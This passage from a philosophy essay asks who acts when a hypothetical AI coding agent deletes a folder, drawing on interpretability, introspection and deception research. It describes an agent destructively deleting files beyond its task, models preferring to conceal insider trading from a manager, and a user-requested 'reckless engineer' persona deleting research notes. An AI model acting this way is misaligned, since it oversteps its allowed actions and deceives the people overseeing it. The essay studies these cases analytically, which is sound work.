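Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise doubts about another of Lindsey's experiments. Lindsey added a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an "injected thought". At the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with something. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected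 thought there too. Both models failed to tell the two situations apart even when "the prompt was manipulated" was a possible answer, so they may have detected only that something was unusual.

That objection applies less directly to the experiment with the inserted word, where the added concept had to match the word. But it suggests a further control. Researchers could use an ordinary prompt to make bread likely to come up, insert the word and ask the same question. If the model claimed the word just as readily, its answer would depend on how much it expected the word, wherever the expectation came from. But a person can expect to do something without intending to, as someone with hay fever may expect to sneeze.

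The way researchers ask also affects the answer. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model almost always denied that anyone had interfered with it, although its activations carried clear signs of the interference. After the model read a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A denial is therefore weak evidence that a model has no access to what happened, and an admission can also be weak evidence that it does, since models tend to answer "yes" when asked whether they noticed anything. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) avoids this problem by altering a model's answer and testing whether the model reacts unprompted. If a coding agent stopped to undo an inserted command without being asked, that would be much closer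 to Frankfurt's guidance than any answer to a question.

### Maps, moves and misleading keys

A coding agent pursues its goal through many steps, and a single word or topic is a poor model of that. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studies a closer case, in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, moves through a grid of walls to a goal square. The researchers drew the grid in text and let the model make one move at a time. They then trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. On 11 by 11 grids, the probe identified 75.7% of the squares correctly. It was good at finding the approximate positions of the agent and the goal but much worse at finding the walls.

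The researchers used these maps to check whether the model's mistakes made sense. A person who walks to a shop that has closed down is acting reasonably if she believes it is still open. Similarly, a wrong move on the real grid might be the right one on the map inside the network. On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves were right according to the decoded map.

The errors in the decoded map may come from the probe, so they don't establish that the agent often acted on false beliefs. Overall, about 87% of the model's moves were right on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded map. If the decoded map guided the model, we would expect its moves to fit that map better than the real grid. The researchers reply that the model's map is blurred, and that its moves fit better when several possible positions are allowed for the agent and the goal. That is plausible, but allowing more positions also makes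 more moves count as right.

If the map guides the model, using patching to move the goal on the map should change where the model goes. But patching one layer at the places where the probe had read the map did not change the moves. They changed only when the researchers replaced the activations in every layer at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or just before the model output its move. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is much like giving it a different grid. So the study provides evidence that the network contains a rough map, but not yet that the map directs the moves.

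The researchers also used a probe to try to read the model's next ten moves from its activations. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, the probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time and all of the first five right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time. This is some evidence of a plan, but paths often continue in a straight line, so a probe that could read only the first move would also beat random guessing.

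In a further experiment, a locked door blocked the way, and the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. They suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it moved towards the key without representing anything the key would help it do. Similarly, the coding agent might delete a folder because obstacles and removal appear together in its training text, rather than because it expects the deletion to help.

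Networks trained on board games provide clearer evidence. Ma and Rui describe earlier research on a network trained to predict moves in Othello. It had developed a representation of the board, which researchers could manipulate to change its behaviour. This shows that the network uses the representation, which the grid study could not show for GPT-OSS-20B. But because the network learned to predict moves, not to win, it may have something like beliefs about the board without having a goal in the game. Ma and Rui also mention 2024 work by Erik Jenner and colleagues, which found evidence that a chess-playing network had learned to look ahead. A network that chooses a move partly because of the position it will lead to represents an expected effect of what it does. There is a stronger case that such a network acts than that the Othello network does, since the Othello network needs to represent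 only the current board.

### Telling a belief from a goal

The philosopher David Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for the attempt to find states such as beliefs and desires inside AI systems. Knowing what a state is about isn't enough to identify it, because a belief and a desire can be about the same thing. For example, a coding agent might represent passing tests because it believes the tests pass or because it wants them to pass.

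A belief works like the detective's list in Anscombe's example and a goal works like the shopper's, which suggests a way to tell them apart. Researchers could find a state that represents the tests as passing and then show the agent an error report. The state should fade if it is a belief, but if it is a goal, it should persist and the agent should keep working. As a second check, researchers could use steering to strengthen the state, which should make the agent stop early if it is a belief and try harder if it is a goal.

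A state that passed both checks might still be cruder than a belief or a goal. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a measurement exceeds a threshold. The rule might be right every time, but nothing in it represents the alteration as such. To rule out something equally crude in the coding agent, researchers would need to show that the state has suitable effects in many situations and in combination with other states. For example, an agent that wants the tests to pass should delete a folder that blocks them if it believes deletion is safe, but move the folder if it believes someone needs it.

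### Deception and whose objective it is

Research on lying raises the same problem, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker means to mislead. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, begins with a system that tosses two coins. The first determines whether it says it will trade on inside information, and the second whether it says it will tell the user. A quarter of the time it announces an illegal trade and a cover-up, though nothing in it aims to deceive anyone. Shkolnikov then describes four mistakes that researchers can make about real models, and tests for each in Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

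It is a mistake to treat what a model says later as evidence of an earlier choice. Shkolnikov told models to choose secretly among ten options and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so the network was in the same state and couldn't have made different choices in different runs. Yet when he asked which option it had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. Once he had put a sampled answer into the text, the model stuck to it about 99% of the time and gave explanations that matched it. A coding agent's account of why it deleted a folder may likewise be written to fit a command already in the log. Models may still sometimes commit to a choice in advance, as Llama-3.1-70B seems to have done when it settled on a food.

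Researchers may also overlook that a model can write an answer other than the one it rated most probable. Shkolnikov asked models questions about an equipment log and recorded the probabilities of the true and false answers before sampling. Where the sampling settings left a false answer possible, about one answer in five was false. Some of these false answers were unlikely draws, in which the model had given the true answer a higher probability.

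A model may prefer a false answer because it has made an error, not because the answer would mislead someone. To test whether misleading someone makes a difference, Shkolnikov had Gemma and Qwen play a trader who had used an inside tip, and varied whether the manager asking about it already knew. The preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen when the manager didn't know. The effect was much larger when questions were phrased positively (59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen) than when they were phrased negatively (8 and 1). These results are still evidence that an expected effect on the listener can influence what a model says.

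The remaining mistake is to assume that a deceptive strategy came from the model. Giving the models a motive to conceal the tip had much less effect than also telling them how to conceal it, which raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. In an exploratory comparison, telling the models that the trader's aim was to maximise returns made them conceal more even when concealment would lose money. The stated aim changed their behaviour, but not because the behaviour would serve that aim. As with the useless key, the models may have been following an association, here between the aim and how ruthless traders behave.

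Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment on deception shows that a model has agency, which he defines as behaviour driven by the system's own objective. Prompts and training can explain all the objectives in these experiments. He contrasts language models with bacteria and Venus flytraps, whose behaviour depends on persistent internal states that their surroundings don't fully determine.

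Shkolnikov compares his definition of agency with Davidson's distinction between a reason that merely justifies an action and the reason that causes it. But Davidson asked only whether the reason caused the action, not where the reason came from, and an employee who does what her manager asks is still acting. Shkolnikov's experiments are valuable controls for studying intentional action, but his definition requires more than either minimal agency or intentional action does.

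Some persistence seems necessary, since a plan can't guide a command if it disappears before the agent finishes writing the command. The experiment with the secret choice shows why this matters, because the model had no earlier choice to carry out or report. But a state that lasted for the few seconds it takes to write a command would be enough for that command, even if the agent forgot everything afterwards.

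### Which deletions researchers could tell apart

Even where their methods succeeded, Lindsey and colleagues captured only a small fraction of what goes on inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. To explain a single deletion, however, researchers need to find only the few differences that separate one explanation from its rivals, and some of those are easy to find.

Investigators can distinguish the garbled command from the other three cases without looking inside the network, by comparing the command in the model's output with the one the operating system received. If they have access to the weights, they can tell the plan from the unlikely draw almost as easily, by rerunning the model on the same text and reading off the probability of the deletion. A probability of 0.9 would fit the plan, and 0.001 would fit the draw.

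Probing a network's activations cannot show whether the sampling code drew an unlikely command or an intruder inserted it. A network with fixed weights computes its activations from the text it receives, so if the text is identical, the activations are too. Asking the model wouldn't help either, since its answer comes from the same activations. Only the sampling software's records, or other evidence of the intrusion, could show which happened.

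The same is true of the plan if the intruder happens to type exactly what the agent was about to write. The network would have contained a real plan, and the deviant part of the causal route would lie outside the network. An ordinary intruder is easier to detect, because the model would probably have given the inserted command a very low probability. That low probability is enough to distinguish the inserted command from a planned one, but not from an unlikely command that the model itself produced through random sampling.

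Interpretability can tell us more about why the unlikely draw was possible at all. Suppose researchers suppress the model's representation of the folder as an obstacle, and the probability of deletion falls from 0.001 to 0.00001. The representation would then account for nearly all of that small probability, which would suggest a weak tendency to clear obstacles away. If the probability stayed at 0.001, it would have to come from something else. Researchers can already do this kind of experiment when they know which features to alter, as they did with "rabbit" and "accountant".

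Distinguishing a real plan from an association between obstacles and deletion is much harder. Researchers would have to show that the agent leaves the folder alone when they make it represent the folder as harmless, and also when it still represents the folder as an obstacle but has learned that deletion won't help. They would have to disturb the agent halfway through and see whether it found another way to pass the tests. They would also have to check that their changes worked through the agent's plan, unlike the added words that small models output at the start of a line. The experiments on rhymes, topics and grids each do part of this in a much simpler setting. Doing all of it for a long session by a capable coding agent is possible in principle, but the failed attempts to redirect GPT-OSS-20B by changing its map suggest how difficult it could be.

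Some disagreements would remain even if researchers knew every activation and every cause. They could agree that a fault had cut off the end of the path in the garbled command and still disagree about whether the agent had deleted the folder by mistake or the deletion had merely happened. If they agreed that a weak tendency had made the unlikely draw possible, they could still disagree about whether a tendency that is usually outweighed can make an output the agent's own. And if the plan passed every test, a follower of Davidson would say that researchers had found the reason that caused the deletion, while a follower of Searle would say that the states involved were not about the folder.

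## Which thing acts: model, character, software system or people

When the user asks what happened to the folder, the coding agent may write, "I deleted it because it was blocking the tests." Even if the planned deletion was an action, we still have to work out what "I" refers to. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) points out that a user sees one name and one column of text, although several programs, databases and models may have helped produce it. The "I" could refer to a model, a service, a character, a session or merely a role in the conversation.

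The main candidates for the agent are these:

- The model is the network's structure together with its trained weights. One model takes part in a great many conversations at once.
- An instance is the model as it runs. A physical instance is a particular piece of hardware running it. A virtual instance is the model at work in a single conversation, whatever hardware does the computing.
- The character is the personality that the text presents, such as a patient and helpful assistant.
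- The software system is the model together with its instructions, tools, stored notes and the programs that connect them.
- The people are the user who set the task and those who built, trained and deployed the system.

All of them contributed to the planned deletion, but contributing is not enough, since a hammer contributes to driving in a nail.

### The model and its instances

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to virtual entities, each tied to the memory of one conversation. He calls them quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief, whether or not the belief is real.

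*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) lists his three reasons for thinking that we are not talking to the model. The model is an abstract function, which need not be running anywhere. It doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different conversations that no one set of beliefs and desires fits it. The first reason is enough to rule out the model as the agent of the deletion, because a function that no computer is running can't delete anything.

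The hardware is no better a candidate for the agent, because a service may handle one message in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, and a single chip may work on several conversations at once. If the hardware were the agent, one machine might have planned the deletion and another carried it out while also handling other users' requests. List likewise attributes free will to the AI system as a whole rather than to the computer, as we attribute it to a person rather than to her brain.

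*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats Chalmers's comparison of the virtual instance to an Amazon shopping cart, which also runs on many machines. The cart is real and reliably keeps what customers put in it, which shows that a virtual thing can exist and persist. This only partly answers the concern that a virtual instance is too insubstantial to be an agent, because a shopping cart pursues no goals and so doesn't show that a virtual thing can act.

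The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything persists when a language model generates text. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect the network's run for one token to its run for the next. If he is right, nothing present when the plan formed lasted long enough to finish the command.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that Birch overlooks the intermediate results that a model stores as it processes each token and uses in later runs. To predict the next token at position 101, Llama 3 70B uses 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 in each of 80 layers for each of the 100 tokens before it). When Claude planned to end a line with "rabbit", such links carried the plan forward from word to word.

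Some services switch models in the middle of a conversation. The new model can't use the old one's stored results, so it has to process the whole transcript to compute its own. If the switch came after the words "His hunger", the new model might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds, one after the other. Chalmers counts one, which he calls a thread, because the second model takes over the conversation from the first. When the same model moves to another server, it recreates almost exactly the same internal states, so the question of whether there are two minds doesn't arise.

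Suppose one model plans to delete the folder but writes only the first word of the command, and a second model completes it. If the first model had written its plan down, the second could follow it. If the plan existed only in the first model's activations, the second may complete the command only because a deletion is the most likely continuation. The thread would then contain both a plan and a matching command, but the plan wouldn't have guided the second model in completing it. For an action this short, the virtual instance is a better candidate for the agent than the thread. The thread is a more plausible agent when several models work on a long project from the same written plan.

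### Characters and the models that produce them

Murray Shanahan and colleagues give the best-known account of the character an AI system plays in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They call the model, together with its sampling code and user interface, a simulator, and the characters it can produce simulacra. In their account, the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, but a character can appear to have them to the extent that the system plays it convincingly.

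In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan says that a language model starts a conversation with a range of characters that would all fit the text so far, rather than committing to one well-defined character. In this it differs from an actor, who usually knows which part she is playing. Shanahan's account agrees with Shkolnikov's finding that models told to choose secretly among ten options had not settled on any of them.

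The account becomes harder to apply once a system has tools. Shanahan and colleagues concede that if a role-playing system can send real emails, the difference between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot". According to the later paper, there is little difference between playing the role of completing a task for a real user and actually completing it, but a system that says it wants to survive is merely playing a role, because it has no self worth preserving. By that standard, the planned deletion could be a genuine attempt to make the tests pass, even if the agent's later regret was only part of the performance.

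Chalmers rejects the comparison with an actor playing a role. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* quotes an online debate in which he wrote, "Claude doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant." Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers who studied planned rhymes, asked what Chalmers would say when the same model continues a transcript in which John F. Kennedy gives his year of birth. Saying that the model realises Kennedy would be odd, and saying that it realises only its idea of Kennedy sounds much like saying that it plays him.

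In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) ask whether the "locus of agency" is the Assistant, the character that developers train a model to present. On what they call the operating system view, it is, and the model is like a simulation engine, with no more goals than the laws of physics. At the other extreme is the view that the model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them. An intermediate possibility is that a simple mechanism switches among characters to keep users engaged, even though no character has that goal.

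In one of their experiments, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in a user's voice. The user was about to toss a coin. If it landed heads, the model would solve a puzzle about dice, and if it landed tails, the model would help to poison a city's water. Asked to continue the message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, it favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred. The same model before its later training usually gave each result about 50%. If the preference belonged only to the Assistant, it should not have affected how a coin landed in somebody else's message. A defender of the operating system view could say that the model was imagining the user as rather like the Assistant too. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence so far settles the matter.

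The inserted command poses a more basic problem for treating the character as the agent. If somebody adds "She burned the letter" to a novelist's manuscript, the heroine burns the letter in the novel, because a character who exists only in a text does whatever the text describes. So if the coding agent were only the character in the transcript, it would have deleted the folder even when an intruder wrote the command. To be the agent of a real deletion, a character must help cause the outputs.

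Some evidence suggests that a character can be the thing that acts. Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" only for a stable set of dispositions that the model's internal states sustain. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that forcibly deletes everything in a folder. The model became malicious in general, and when asked whom it would invite to dinner, it named Hitler. In Beckmann and Butlin's own experiment, a long conversation had led Qwen 3 32B to present itself as a conscious being. Asked ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then altered the activations it had stored while writing its earlier replies, without changing the text, and it called itself a "language model" all ten times.

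Beckmann and Butlin therefore add two candidates. One is the part of a conversation in which a single persona is active. The other is the set of mechanisms that produces that persona in every conversation where it appears. One objection is that people survive changes of personality. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became impulsive and rude after an iron rod went through his head, but most people think he was still the same man. Beckmann and Butlin reply that we count him as the same man largely because he had the same body, and that a language model has nothing comparable.

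### Make-believe and borrowed words

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, places the character in users' imagination. He accepts the common philosophical view that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless because the chatbot doesn't intend to communicate. (Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend a similar view in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*.) But he argues that users play a game of make-believe in which the words have meaning and the chatbot is a character. An object can have a role in such a game whatever its maker intended, as when a banana serves as the dagger that kills Caesar.

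Mallory uses this idea to reinterpret the story of the chatbot ELIZA. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked when his secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Weizenbaum concluded that such programs could delude normal people. Mallory thinks it more likely that she was imagining a therapist while knowing there wasn't one. He adds that make-believe can teach us about the real world. For example, someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where Crotone is.

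Mallory wrote only about speech by chatbots that existed in 2023. Deleting a folder is different, because the operating system carries out the command whether or not anyone imagines anything. A fictionalist could answer that the deletion is real but the character who performed it is not. In that case, either one of the people involved deleted the folder or nobody did.

One could also deny that the system acts by saying that it only passes on what people have written, as a library does. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view bibliotechnism and begin by defending it. If the wind blows a page about Shakespeare into a photocopier, the copy still refers to Shakespeare because the person who wrote the page did. New sentences can also get their meaning from people. If a program takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces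 the name with another from its data, the result, "Plato was born in 1564", is false but meaningful, because both its words and its grammar come from people. A program that picked words at random might by luck produce a sentence that looks sensible, but it would have no more meaning than letters formed by wind in sand.

The view has difficulty explaining new names. Suppose the coding agent finds a bug that nobody has noticed, calls it "the Tuesday bug" and uses that name for the rest of the session. The name can't get its reference from the training text, because nobody there used it for this bug. The simplest explanation is that the agent intended to name the bug. Lederman and Mahowald say this counts as evidence of intentions if, as Dennett thought, a system has intentions whenever they explain its behaviour well. They don't claim it shows that the system is conscious or intelligent.

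Even if bibliotechnism were true, the people who wrote the training text would not have deleted the folder. If a reader follows instructions from a library book, she performs the action, not the author. A library always has a reader who can do the acting, but when a coding agent runs by itself, the nearest thing to a reader is the user, who may not have seen the command.

### Goals that come from people

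Popa argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that we can't understand what an AI system does without considering the people whose goals it serves. Her example is a mental health monitoring program that overestimates the risk of self-harm when the information is unclear. To make sense of this, we need to know not only how the program works but also that its designers want people to seek help. If the program fails, responsibility may lie with the designers, and perhaps also with the medical staff who thought it suitable for the patient.

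Popa still allows such systems minimal agency. They can find their own ways to pursue a goal and set smaller goals along the way, though people supply the overall goal. In the planned deletion, the user set the goal of passing the tests, and the system added the smaller goal of getting rid of the folder. Popa's argument gives us a reason to hold people responsible, but it doesn't imply that they performed the deletion.

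The philosopher Sven Nyholm takes a similar view of self-driving cars. He thinks they have limited agency of their own but act in collaboration with people, who bear the responsibility because they choose the destination, supervise the car and can stop or change it.

Strasser and Wilby (2023), in *The AI-Stance*, ask what kind of collaboration this could be. Philosophers usually require both partners in a joint action to intend the result, so two people making hollandaise sauce are not collaborating if one of them is doing it at gunpoint. Artificial systems don't meet the full requirements, but Strasser and Wilby think some do more than a tool does. They propose an intermediate category, minimal joint action, in which the partners share a goal but only the human is a full moral agent. They think Davidson draws too sharp a line between creatures with a whole network of beliefs and creatures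 with none, since infants can take part in joint activities long before they could meet his standard.

They also recommend an "AI-stance", which falls between Dennett's design stance and his intentional stance. Someone taking this stance treats a system as rational only within the domain it was designed for, because its behaviour stops making sense elsewhere. This suits a robot with one job better than it suits current coding agents, which can handle many kinds of work.

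Even if the user and the coding agent are repairing the software together, they may not have deleted the folder together. When two people carry a piano upstairs and one of them kicks over a vase to clear the way, they move the piano together, but only one of them breaks the vase. Similarly, the user shared the aim of passing the tests but did not know about the plan to delete the folder.

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, reject the search for the right candidate. They argue that agency is a status people give a system in particular social settings, not a property of the system. In some languages, including Samoan, speakers can mark the one who acts with a special grammatical form, which lets anthropologists observe whom they treat as an agent. In one study, some participants came to regard a chatbot as an agent, while others didn't see the same chatbot that way. Timaite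 and Castelle warn that companies benefit when the public sees their products as agents, because blame can then shift from the company to the product.

That warning is worth heeding whatever agency turns out to be. But the broader claim, like Tollon's view that we ascribe agency, has trouble explaining how everyone could be wrong about who acted. In the case of the inserted command, for example, everyone might be wrong until the records revealed an intruder. Timaite and Castelle could reply that the practice of attributing agency includes rules for correcting mistakes. But following those rules would mean finding out who wrote the command, and that fact doesn't depend on whom people attribute it to.

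### A character the user asked for

Suppose the user tells the coding agent to make the tests pass while playing Rex, a reckless engineer who removes anything in his way. The agent deletes the folder of research notes and writes, "Rex never asks permission."

Rex deleted the notes in the story, but the notes were real. If an actor playing Brutus knowingly stabs a colleague with a real knife, it is the actor who stabbed him, not Brutus. So if Rex is only a part, we have to identify what was playing him. On Shanahan's account, it is the simulator, which has no goals. On Beckmann and Butlin's, it could be the Assistant persona, playing Rex as a more superficial role.

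They cite research suggesting that this difference has practical effects. When a helpful assistant plays Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, it still refuses harmful requests, but it stops refusing if researchers induce the character more deeply. One could test Rex by adding a note to the project that says the folder contains the only copy of the research. If the agent drops the role and asks the user what to do, the Assistant was in control all along, like Frankfurt's driver coasting downhill, and the deletion was the Assistant's action. If Rex stays reckless whatever the note says, the persona producing the commands is no longer the Assistant in any useful sense.

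*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that characters emerge from the conversation between user and model, and compares them to characters in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. This gives the user a larger part than Birch does, since he looks for the character's mind inside the model. If characters emerge this way, the user helped to create Rex and may be responsible for his recklessness. But helping to create an agent isn't the same as performing its actions, just as parents don't perform the actions of their children.

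Whether the user deleted the notes depends on whether anything else did. If nothing in the system is an agent, the system was a tool and the user deleted the notes with it, probably without meaning to, just as Davidson's officer sank the *Bismarck* without meaning to. If the Assistant or Rex acted, the user only got it to delete them, just as someone who dares a friend to jump into a lake doesn't jump. So sceptics about AI agency may have to say that the user did more.

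### Two agents of one deletion

An action can belong to more than one candidate. If a clerk shreds a file because her company has a policy of destroying old records, she and the company have both shredded it. The single act of shredding serves her aim of finishing her list and the company's aim of clearing its archive. If she had shredded the file out of spite, the action would have been hers alone, even if a court made the company pay.

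Two things can be involved in the same action without being two agents. When a woman kicks a ball, her foot moves it, but her foot isn't a second agent, because it has no aims and can't correct its own course. The same test applies to the parts of an AI system. If the Assistant is the way a virtual instance is disposed to behave, then "the instance" and "the Assistant" describe the same candidate agent. If the model had hidden goals and played the Assistant to serve them, there could be two agents, possibly with different goals.

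A software system can more easily do something that a model inside it did not do. Suppose one model writes commands and a second reviews them before they run. The first writes a harmless command, and the second replaces it with a deletion because the folder is blocking the tests. The deletion is an inserted command relative to the first model, but it may be part of the whole system's plan, so the system could have deleted the folder even though the model the user was talking to did not. A deletion inserted by an outside intruder is different because it serves no aim of either model or of the system.

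The user's position can be like the company's. If the user has left a standing instruction to delete any folder that blocks the tests, almost any competent model would have deleted this one, and the deletion is the user's action as well as the system's. If the user asked only for the tests to pass, the system chose to delete the folder, and the user is more like a company whose clerk shredded a file without being told to.
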